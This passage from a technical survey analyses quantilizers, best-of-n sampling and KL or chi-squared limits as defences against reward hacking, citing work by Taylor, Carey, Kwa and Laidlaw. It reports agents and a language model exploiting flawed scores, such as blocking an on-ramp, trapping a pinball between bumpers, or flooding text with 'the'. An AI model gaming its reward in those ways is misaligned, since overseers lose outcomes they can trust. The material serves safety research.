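3. Among all distributions whose density ratio never exceeds t, the one with the highest expected score gives the top-scoring plans t times their prior probability until it has no probability left to give. That is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

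If π includes a plan that the prior never produces, there is no guarantee, because the adversary can give that plan any cost without affecting the average cost under the prior.

Real errors are not chosen by an adversary, so the guarantee may be too pessimistic. A designer who knew that the worst errors were at the top of the ranking could discard the top 1% of plans and draw from the next 9%. In the three-plan example, this leaves only good plans and raises the mean true value from 0.79 to 0.80. Against an adversary, discarding the top 1% is a mistake because the density ratio rises from 10 to 11, the adversary can move the cost into the remaining 9%, and the system loses the plans with the highest scores.

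### Scores that leave out benefits

Taylor's guarantee assumes that a score can only be too high. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also considers scores that are too low. Carey writes the true reward as the score plus an implicit reward *I*, which covers everything the designer cares about but left out of the score. The prior consists of a teacher's demonstrations. Carey assumes that *I* averages at least −k over them, because a teacher may leave a requirement out of the score only if the demonstrations satisfy it.

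Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on how large or small the implicit reward can be. In the table, imitation means drawing from the prior, and optimization means choosing the highest-scoring plan.

| Implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | A quantilizer | E_Q[r] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Optimization or imitation, whichever guarantees more | max r − c, or E_p[r] − k |
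| No limit either way | Imitation | E_p[r] − k |

The first row follows from Taylor's argument. If I is never above c, then c − I is never negative, and its average under the prior is at most c + k. A quantilizer can raise that average to at most (c + k)/q, and rearranging gives the formula. When c is zero, the formula reduces to Taylor's original guarantee.

Even a small hidden benefit weakens the guarantee considerably. With q = 10%, the last term in the formula is 9c. If plans in the three-plan example could have hidden benefits of up to 0.1, the guarantee for q = 10% would fall from 0.79 to −0.11, while imitation would still guarantee 0.53. This happens because hidden benefits can offset hidden costs in the demonstrations, and a quantilizer may then keep the plans with the costs and discard those with the benefits.

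In the second row, losses have a limit but benefits don't. An adversary can assign the full loss of c to every plan the quantilizer keeps, and balance the average with a large benefit on the plans it discards. The quantilizer would then have done better to choose the highest-scoring plan, which also loses no more than c. Carey's theorem for this case claims that no strategy can beat even the smaller of the two guarantees, but the proof only establishes that none can beat the larger. That is still enough to conclude that quantilizers are inferior here.

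If hidden harms and benefits can be arbitrarily large, any departure from the prior can be disastrous. Suppose the top tenth of plans have a hidden harm of 900 each and the rest have a hidden benefit of 100. The average under the prior is zero, so the demonstrations meet Carey's condition with k = 0. But a quantilizer with q = 10% samples only from the top tenth, so it causes a harm of 900 every time. Multiplying all these numbers by a million would make the harm a million times larger and still satisfy the condition. MIRI likewise reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

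This last result depends on harms and benefits canceling in the average. Taylor's guarantee holds again if the designer can instead limit the average size of the error, counting overestimates and underestimates alike. A plan's true value is at least its score minus the size of its error, and that size is a nonnegative cost. In the example with harms of 900 and benefits of 100, the average size is 180, so the designer would know that the score is inaccurate.

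Carey also warns about methods that choose a single action by maximizing a weighted sum of score and similarity to the demonstrations. In a continuous action space, each action has a prior probability of zero, so the density ratio is unbounded, and so is the possible loss. The method must sample from a spread of actions to get any guarantee.

### Experiments with demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that a system can exploit.

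| Task | Demonstrations | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley to a finish line | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Minus one for each step taken |
| Hopper: make a one-legged robot move forward | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance traveled |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

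For each task, Carey ranked the demonstrations by score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared this network with one trained on all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the score. The paper's methods text gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption of the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The caption is probably right, because the discussion of the results also mentions q = 0.01.

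The optimizer exploited the score in all three tasks. In Mountain Car it stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, in Hopper it leaned forward and fell over, and in Video Pinball it kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer in each task.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation than against the optimizer. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation, but those with larger fractions were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks therefore holds against the optimizer, but it holds against imitation only in Hopper.

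The pattern also doesn't match the theory. Video Pinball is the only task where the guarantee applies, because its implicit reward is never above zero, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. Carey points to two gaps between theory and practice: the system has only a sample from the prior, and the network only approximates the top fraction of it. The first gap could be serious, because at q = 0.01 only about 38 demonstrations remain in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Hopper, the program also applied the average of the network's predicted movements for each joint instead of sampling one. An average of two movements may be one that nobody demonstrated, so the limit of 1/q doesn't strictly apply.

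These experiments are good evidence that imitating selected demonstrations is safer than maximizing a bad score. They are much weaker evidence that imitating selected demonstrations is better than imitating all of them, and five runs per setting on three small tasks are not enough to settle that question.

### Best-of-n sampling

*Quantilization*, a reference entry on the AI safety and rationality forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But anyone who can sample from the prior and compute the score can approximate one. The usual method is best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n draws. Developers often use it with language models because it requires no further training.

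A plan x can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most n · p(x). The density ratio is therefore at most n, and a nonnegative hidden cost averages at most nk. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit.

Best-of-n differs from a quantilizer in how it spreads probability below that limit. Let u be a plan's rank in the prior, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The best of n draws falls below rank u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the ratio of the best-of-n density to the prior density, n · uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 10, this ratio is 10 at the very top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. A quantilizer with q = 10% has a ratio of 10 throughout the top tenth and zero everywhere else.

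Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the plans that best-of-n selects gives the KL divergence:

ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. Many papers treated the resulting formula for KL divergence as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit when the model has a finite number of possible outputs. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Always giving the better answer has a KL divergence of ln 2 (0.69 nats) from this model, so the true divergence never exceeds that, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one.

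*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. Rényi divergences of higher order give more weight to large density ratios. At infinite order the bound becomes ln n, the logarithm of the largest density ratio that best-of-n allows.

In the three-plan example, best-of-n selects an ordinary plan when all n draws are ordinary, which happens with probability 0.899ⁿ. It selects a flawed plan when at least one draw is flawed, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

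| Draws n | Ordinary plans | Flawed plans | KL divergence (nats) | Upper limit on KL | Mean true value | Quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 1.0% | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 1.4% | 3.9% | 2.21 | 2.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 2.43 | 3.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 63% | 4.56 | 5.91 | 0.29 | 0 |

With 10 draws, best-of-n does worse than the corresponding quantilizer because the draws often include nothing better than an ordinary plan. With 1,000 draws it does better, but only because 37% of the time the draws happen to include no flawed plan.

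With more computing power, a designer can better approximate a true quantilizer by drawing 1,000 plans and choosing at random among the best 100. Each draw is plan x with probability p(x), and the system then chooses that draw with probability at most 1/100. The density ratio is therefore at most 1,000/100, or 10, the same limit as for q = 10%. In the three-plan example, the mean true value is about 0.78, compared with 0.69 for best-of-10, which also has a limit of 10.

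Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of its comparisons with a single draw from the prior, and they find very good tradeoffs between win rate and KL divergence for n below 1,000. The sample with the higher score wins each comparison, so a high win rate doesn't rule out error selection. At n = 1,000 the limit is 99.9%, and in the three-plan example most of the winning plans are worthless.

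Sampling becomes impractical when q is very small, because a plan from the top fraction q appears only once in every 1/q draws on average. One proposed alternative is to train two systems against each other. The first chooses actions, and the second bets, at odds set by q, on whether an action came from the first system or from the prior. If the first system took some recognizable type of action more than 1/q times as often as the prior does, the second could win on average by betting on it, and training would discourage the first from taking it. This would limit only the kinds of cost that the second system can learn to recognize, so it lacks Taylor's protection against every possible cost.

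### Repeated choices

Taylor's limit of 1/q on the density ratio applies to a single choice. If a system quantilizes separately at each of m independent steps, the density ratio of the whole sequence can reach (1/q)ᵐ. With q = 0.1 and five steps, that is 100,000. A sequence of only top-tenth actions has a probability of one in 100,000 under the prior, but the system produces such a sequence every time.

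Ranking whole sequences instead keeps the ratio at 1/q. Suppose a system chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and the prior is uniform. With q = 12.5%, quantilizing each choice separately makes both numbers at least 0.875. Only one pair in 64 satisfies this under the prior, so a harm that such pairs cause can become 64 times as likely. Quantilizing the pair draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, such as 0.6 and 0.95. Every harm then becomes at most 8 times as likely, although the average score is lower.

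Compounding matters only if harm comes from combinations of actions. If each step causes its own harm and these harms add up, the total grows by a factor of at most 1/q, however many independent steps there are. Designers may not know whether harms add up in this way. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share each minute, while another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and runs the result as software after a million of them. If the prior gives each choice a probability of one half, a quantilizer that can at most double that probability at each step can still choose every bit with certainty, and so write any software that fits in a million bits. A quantilizer that optimizes only trading profits is unlikely to choose trades for this purpose, but the limit on each step doesn't prevent it.

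Quantilizing is difficult in practice because the number of possible policies, or rules for choosing an action in every situation, is enormous. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows how to quantilize at the level of policies in a Markov decision process, which models a task as states, available actions, and probabilities of moving between states. The hidden cost is an unknown penalty in the reward. The resulting policy needs only the current state, not the whole history, and an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

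This partly answers Kolb's doubt that a ranking of whole policies can guide separate decisions. The ranking can guide them in a finite process that the designer can write down, but a realistic task may have far too many states for even a polynomial-time algorithm. The penalty must also depend only on what the process records. In the trading example, the states would have to include the recorded choices, and a million binary choices have 2^1,000,000 possible records.

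### Few bits and rare successes

Another objection is that a quantilizer is little more than an optimizer whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits. Restricting an AI system's output is an older safety proposal, and people who find it inadequate may see no reason to trust a quantilizer.

To show the equivalence, let q be 2⁻ⁿ and use a fixed pseudorandom generator to list draws from the prior. A plan from the top fraction q will almost certainly appear within a few times 2ⁿ draws, so its position in the list takes only slightly more than n bits to write down. An optimizer that can output that many bits can therefore do at least as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the prior is a distribution over random computer programs, any plan that n bits can describe has a prior probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will then choose plans at least as good as the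 optimizer's.

The second half of the argument fails for other priors. A short program that does great harm may be common among random programs but extremely rare among the things people do. With a prior of human behavior, the first half is also fairly reassuring. A system that selects the best of 1,000 human drafts contributes only the number of the draft it picks, which is about 10 bits, and people supply the rest. For q = 10%, it contributes 3.3 bits.

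A more serious problem is that useful tasks may require a very small q. Almost no random sequence of motor commands would get a robot to make coffee, so a quantilizer over random commands would need an extremely small q to succeed. People operating the robot with a joystick might succeed half the time, and a quantilizer with q = 25% over their behavior could succeed every time. A better prior therefore allows a larger q, which makes language models attractive as the trusted distribution.

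The guarantee is weak for tasks that people rarely manage. If experts solve a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably. A disaster that the experts would cause once in a billion attempts could then happen once in a thousand. Splitting the problem into steps doesn't avoid this. If success requires six steps that experts each get right one time in ten, quantilizing each step at q = 10% can get all six right, but it allows the density ratio to reach a million. Quantilizing the whole plan at q = 10% limits the ratio to 10 but raises the chance of success only to one in 100,000.

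Taylor suggests that designers might relax the limit for some effects and keep it for others. MIRI calls this "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires the system to have a low impact only within a specified domain. This could allow stronger optimization where mistakes would do little harm, if the designer can identify in advance where they would do serious harm.

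## How much a rare error can grow under each limit

A KL penalty limits only an average over plans, so the probability of a rare failure can grow far more under it than under a quantilizer, which limits each plan separately.

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence falls between the two. It is also an average over plans, but it squares each change in the density ratio first:

χ²(π ‖ p) = Σ p(x) · (π(x)/p(x) − 1)²

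Expanding the square shows that this equals the average density ratio under π, minus one. A plan that becomes 10,000 times as likely counts as 10,000 in this average, but only as ln 10,000, about 9.2, in the KL average.

### Three inequalities

Let c(x) again be the hidden cost, the amount by which the score overestimates plan x. Suppose it averages k under the prior, with standard deviation s. Each limit then gives an upper bound on the average hidden cost under π.

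| Limit on π | Bound on the average hidden cost | What must be finite under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 1/q | k/q | The average of c |
| χ² divergence at most D | k + s · √D | The variance of c |
| KL divergence at most D | (D + ln E_p[exp(tc)]) / t, for any t > 0 | The average of exp(tc) for some t > 0 |

The first bound is Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers. The χ² bound takes two steps.

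1. Write the change in the average cost as E_π[c] − k = Σ p(x) · (π(x)/p(x) − 1) · (c(x) − k). Subtracting k inside the sum makes no difference, because the changes in probability add up to zero.
2. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Here those are √χ² and s.

The KL bound is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, and it follows from the derivation of the tilted distribution. That derivation gave an exact formula for the expected score minus the KL penalty. With c in place of the score and t in place of λ, the formula becomes

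E_π[c] − KL(π ‖ p)/t = (1/t) · (ln E_p[exp(tc)] − KL(π ‖ π_t))

where π_t is the prior tilted by exp(tc). The last KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only increase the right-hand side. Rearranging gives the bound, which holds for every positive t, so the designer can use whichever t makes it smallest.

The conditions in the last column matter when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that, under the prior, the hidden cost c exceeds z with probability 1/z³ for every z ≥ 1, so its average is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. If no plan can become more than 100 times as likely, the worst distribution draws from the costliest 1% of plans, and the average cost is 7.0. A χ² limit of 99 keeps the average below 10.2. A KL limit of 4.6 nats gives no bound, because the average of exp(tc) under the prior is infinite for every positive t.

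### A failure with a probability of one in a million

The limits also differ greatly when the harm from an error has an upper bound. Suppose one kind of failure has a prior probability ε of one in a million, and each limit allows as much movement from the prior as a 1% quantilizer makes: a density ratio of 100, a χ² divergence of 99, or a KL divergence of ln 100 (about 4.6 nats).

The distribution with the most failures raises their probability to some P and scales down everything else evenly, since any other change would use up distance without adding failures. The density-ratio cap gives P = 100ε. For the other two limits, P solves

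(P − ε)² / (ε(1 − ε)) = 99 for χ², and

P · ln(P/ε) + (1 − P) · ln((1 − P)/(1 − ε)) = 4.6 for KL.

| Prior probability of failure | Density ratio at most 100 | χ² at most 99 | KL at most 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| One in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

If a failure's prior probability drops from one in a million to one in a billion, its worst-case probability falls by a factor of 1,000 under the ratio cap and about 32 under the χ² limit, but only from 38% to 25% under the KL limit. A designer who relies on a KL limit therefore gains little from showing that a failure is extremely rare under the prior.

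A system can reach these figures. If the failure scores highest and all other plans score the same, a system sampling from the tilted distribution with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats fails 38% of the time. Usually some of the shift from the prior goes toward good plans instead. In the three-plan example at λ = 12, the KL divergence is 1.54 nats. At that divergence, flawed plans could make up as much as 31% of the total, but they make up 8%.

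### The worst case behind a KL penalty

Taylor's quantilizer maximizes the guaranteed true value when an adversary chooses the score's errors. Maximizing the expected score minus a KL penalty does the same against a more restricted adversary.

1. Let the adversary choose any error e(x), positive or negative, as long as the average of exp(λe) under the prior is at most a constant B.
2. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality with t = λ, the average error under π is at most (KL(π ‖ p) + ln B)/λ.
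3. The adversary can reach this maximum by choosing e(x) = (ln(π(x)/p(x)) + ln B)/λ. Then exp(λe) is B times the density ratio, and its average under the prior is exactly B.
4. The lowest possible true value is therefore E_π[r] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ p) − (ln B)/λ.

The last term doesn't depend on π, so the best system against this adversary maximizes the usual KL-regularized objective.

The restriction in the first step limits the error on a single plan to ln(B/p(x))/λ, so the largest permitted overestimate grows only with the logarithm of the plan's rarity. With B = 1 and λ = 12, the adversary can overrate a one-in-a-million plan by at most 1.15, and making that plan a thousand times rarer raises the limit by 0.58. Taylor's adversary can overrate a plan by up to k/p(x), which would grow a thousandfold with the same change in rarity.

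The error on the flawed plans in the three-plan example exceeds this limit. These plans have a prior probability of 0.001, so with B = 1 the adversary could overrate them by at most 0.58, but the score overrates them by 1.0. Allowing an error that large requires a B of about 164, which lowers the guaranteed true value at λ = 12 from 0.63 to 0.21. A 10% quantilizer guarantees 0.79.

### KL penalties with heavy-tailed errors

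Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a stronger inequality would not supply the missing bound for heavy-tailed errors. With r = v + e as before, they call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding z, multiplied by exp(tz), goes to infinity as z does, for every positive t.

The first theorem is that if scores under the prior are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some distribution has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the prior arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs such a distribution.

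1. Choose a high threshold z and raise the probability of scoring above it to a/z, for some constant a. Leave the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged.
2. The average score rises by at least about a, because a share a/z of the plans now scores more than z.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (a/z) · ln(1/P(r > z)), where P(r > z) is the prior probability of scoring above z.
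4. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P(r > z)) grows more slowly than any multiple of z. The KL divergence therefore shrinks to zero as z increases, while the gain in score remains.

For example, suppose P(r > z) is 1/z³ under the prior. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 15 to the average score and produces a KL divergence from the prior of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P(r > z) equal to exp(−z), raising the probability of a score above 1,000 to 1% would add 10 and produce a divergence of 9.9 nats.

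Under Theorem 2, when the tail is light, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average, and any gain in the average goes to zero as the KL divergence does. Kwa and colleagues prove this by noting that the extreme case is a tilted distribution, whose average is finite when the tail is light enough.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The score depends only on the finished text. The proof multiplies the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its score, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions of texts equals that between the corresponding distributions of scores. It then calculates the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution of texts.

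Together these theorems imply that if the error makes the score heavy-tailed but true value is light-tailed, some systems have an enormous average score and almost zero KL divergence from the prior. By Theorem 2, their true value is no better than the prior's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means that the optimization achieves nothing, not that it makes the system worse than the prior.

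The theorems show that such systems exist, but training may not produce them. With a heavy-tailed score, the KL-regularized objective can increase without limit, so it has no optimum and the result depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think true value could increase in this case, but think failure is more likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target. Once the average score is very large, a system gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

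Kwa and colleagues tested this by training a one-billion-parameter language model. A reward model's score served as the true value, and they added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted the penalty toward a KL target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, the word dominated its text, and the score exceeded a billion. They note that limiting the reward to a fixed range would have prevented this, so heavy-tailed error doesn't make the failure inevitable.

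However, limiting the reward can also cause errors. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so extreme losses can be very large, but a trading system with a bounded reward would have no incentive to limit their size.

Theorem 4 covers the favorable case. If error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The paper's proof is circular because one step assumes that the average is already infinite, but independence allows a short alternative. The tilt exp(λ(v + e)) splits into exp(λv) times exp(λe), so true value has the same tilted distribution as it would without error. As λ increases, that distribution shifts toward ever higher values. This argument requires tails that fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do, because otherwise the tilted distribution is undefined when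 λ is large enough.

### How much of a high score is real

Kwa and colleagues obtained similar results for conditioning on a score above a threshold. The simplest case is one in which true value and error are independent and normal, each with mean zero. A fixed share of any score is then real:

E[v | r] = r · (variance of v) / (variance of v + variance of e)

If the standard deviation is 2 for true value and 1 for the error, true value's share of the score is 80% on average, so a plan that scores 10 has an average true value of 8. Raising the threshold still raises true value, but it raises the error too.

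Theorem 6 generalizes this to any independent error whose probability of exceeding z + 1, relative to its probability of exceeding z, goes to zero as z grows. The proof takes any level m and compares plans whose true value is below m with plans whose true value is above m + 1. To reach the same threshold, the worse plans need an error at least 1 larger. As the threshold rises, that extra error becomes relatively less likely, so the better plans eventually far outnumber the worse ones among those that reach it. This holds for every m, so average true value grows without limit.

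For heavy-tailed errors, Theorem 5 gives the opposite result. It assumes that the error is independent of true value and subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It also assumes that true value has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the plans that pass approaches its average under the prior. The proof relies on how slowly a heavy tail falls. If the probability of an error above z is 1/z³, an error above 100 has a 97% chance of also being above 101. A plan's true value therefore makes almost no difference to its chance of passing. Plans that pass because their true value is exceptionally high, or because value and error are both fairly high, are too rare to affect the average.

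Kwa and colleagues checked these results with best-of-n on artificial distributions, with n from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials per setting. Best-of-n caps density ratios, and the cap loosens as n grows. In most settings, the error's standard deviation was half that of true value. True value rose steadily with n when the error was normal. When the error was moderately heavy-tailed, true value rose at first and then fell, usually from somewhere between 100 and 1,000 draws. When the error was extremely heavy-tailed, true value never rose noticeably.

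Light tails are not enough if the error depends on true value. In a counterexample from the paper, true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. For plans whose true value lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. For all other plans, the score has no error. The error has light tails and averages zero at every true value.

If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every plan, the true value would average a fifth of any high score, or 10 for a score of 50. In the counterexample, a plan can score 50 because its true value is 50, or because its true value is ordinary and its error is huge. The second is far more probable, so the average true value stays below 1. As the score grows, this average approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because plans with a true value near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. With either limit,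 the average true value eventually stops improving.

Scoring the best plans more accurately therefore made the result worse, because plans with a true value above 1 lost the lucky errors that would have let them compete with ordinary plans. The three-plan example fails for a similar reason. Its errors have no heavy tail, since the largest is only 1.0, but that error occurs only on worthless plans.

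### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues also examined the score distributions of two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They had both models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, then had Starling score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model.

The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens included one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail, but they were also consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic prior than random tokens.

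Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. Their best sequence scored about 2.2, not far above ordinary text, and the natural log of its probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Conditioning on a high score would raise the average far more for the same KL divergence.

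This 2024 evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the two models' errors had light tails. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and the results may not hold for larger models or other kinds of score. Light tails also don't explain why strong optimization of small reward models eventually lowers true quality, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on true value, a problem that a KL penalty may not be able to correct.

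### Limiting the states a system visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee that does not require independence. A designer can reasonably expect a score to correlate with true reward in the situations the base policy (the prior) normally encounters, and they call such a score a correlated proxy. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

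A learned score can meet this condition. For example, if its mean squared error under the base policy is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9.

The guarantee concerns the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Let ρ be the correlation, and measure improvements over the base policy in standard deviations under that policy. Then

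improvement in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [improvement in score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues standardize the score and the true reward, then subtract ρ times the true reward from the score. The remainder averages zero under the base policy and has variance 1 − ρ². The χ² inequality limits how far its average can rise, and rearranging gives the guarantee.

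In the three-plan example, the correlation under the prior is 0.94. For a 10% quantilizer, χ² divergence is about 9 and the formula guarantees a true value of at least 0.72; the actual value is 0.79. For a system that draws only flawed plans, χ² is 999 and the guarantee is −0.02, just below the actual value of 0. The designer would therefore know from this correlation that drawing only flawed plans might be disastrous.

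For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which a better policy exists but no policy has a guaranteed improvement above zero. The guarantee also requires the new policy to avoid anything the base policy never does.

Developers usually limit how much the choice of action changes in each state, rather than limiting the occupancy measure. Small changes in action can add up to a large change in how much time the agent spends in each state. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and moves to an irreversible bad one with probability 1% at each step, and each step counts for 1% less than the one before. The agent spends about half of its discounted time in the bad state. Raising the probability to 2% changes its choices in the good state by only 0.004 nats per step, but raises the time in the bad state to about two thirds. Using a similar construction, Laidlaw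 and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family, including KL and χ² penalties on actions, can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

When a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, the two kinds of limit are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for systems that hold long conversations or use tools.

They compared the limits on five tasks:

- **Traffic:** self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the score is average speed. Without a limit, they blocked an on-ramp so that highway traffic could move freely.
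- **Pandemic:** a policy sets the level of restrictions, and the score leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose:** a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the score puts saving money on insulin ahead of health.
- **Language model:** a small reward model supplies the score and a larger one stands in for true reward.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a small grid, but it can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

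To limit the occupancy measure, they trained a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those of the base policy. Its output estimates the density ratio, which the training program uses to reduce the score. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

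| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | — | — |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

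Limiting states and actions with χ² gave the best result in the table on all four tasks where this differs from limiting actions alone. The advantage was largest for glucose, where limiting actions alone did not improve on the base policy. For the language model, χ² did slightly better than KL, but by less than the variation between KL runs.

The results were less consistent when Laidlaw and colleagues limited only the states. In traffic, a χ² limit on states reached −2.18, barely better than the base policy. In the pandemic task, a KL limit on states did best, at −10.24, but training on the true reward reached −2.65. They chose each penalty strength by the true reward it produced, which a designer can't do when the true reward is unknown. However, they reported that χ² and occupancy limits worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice would do less harm.

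### Why distance doesn't rank methods by vulnerability

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) examines whether a method that moves further from the prior is more exposed to scoring errors. It considers three ways of improving a language model: training its weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt.

Wahi shows that if one method can reach every distribution that another can, its worst possible error is at least as large. The three limits in the one-in-a-million example meet this condition, because any distribution with density ratios of at most 100 has a χ² divergence of at most 99, and any distribution with a χ² divergence of at most 99 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100. Training, selection and prompting may not meet it, so ranking them in general would need some other basis.

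How far a method can move from the prior doesn't determine how large its average error can get. In Wahi's simplest example, the prior gives three worthless outputs equal probability, and the score overrates the second by 1, so the average error equals the second output's probability. One method can either stay at the prior or move to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. That move is 0.280 nats, but it makes the overrated output less likely, so the method's largest average error is the 0.33 it has at the prior. Another method can either stay at the prior or move to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. That move is only 0.013 nats, but it raises the average error to 0.40.

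Limiting the distance from the prior can still limit the damage if the error has a known range. If the largest and smallest errors differ by M, moving D nats from the prior changes the average error by at most M · √(D/2). Once D exceeds 2 nats, this bound exceeds M and gives no information. The number of edits to a prompt does not measure this distance, since a single line can change a model's behavior considerably. In one production system that Wahi describes, revising the prompt to use a judge's vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but did not change the system's precision in identifying defects.

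A second example has five outputs and two faulty scores. Score A overrates two rare outputs, while score B overrates the most common one.

| Output | Prior | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi calculates exact results for several methods without running a language model. The average true value under the prior is 0.31. With score A, tilting raises the average to a peak of 0.67, but it falls back to 0.40 by λ = 20. Best-of-n raises it to a peak of 0.68, but it then falls toward 0.10 as the method concentrates on output e.

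Another method, a simple stand-in for prompting, can shift probability only along one fixed ranking of the outputs, and only by a limited amount. With score A, it moves 1.2 nats from the prior and raises true value to 0.60. With score B and the same limit, it moves only 0.4 nats but lowers true value to 0.04, because output a already made up half of the prior.

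## When the prior itself is wrong

All the limits so far measure distance from a prior that the designer trusts. In practice, a program can rarely sample from a trusted source, such as a careful person. The designer usually has a model that imitates the person, so the system stays close to the model instead.

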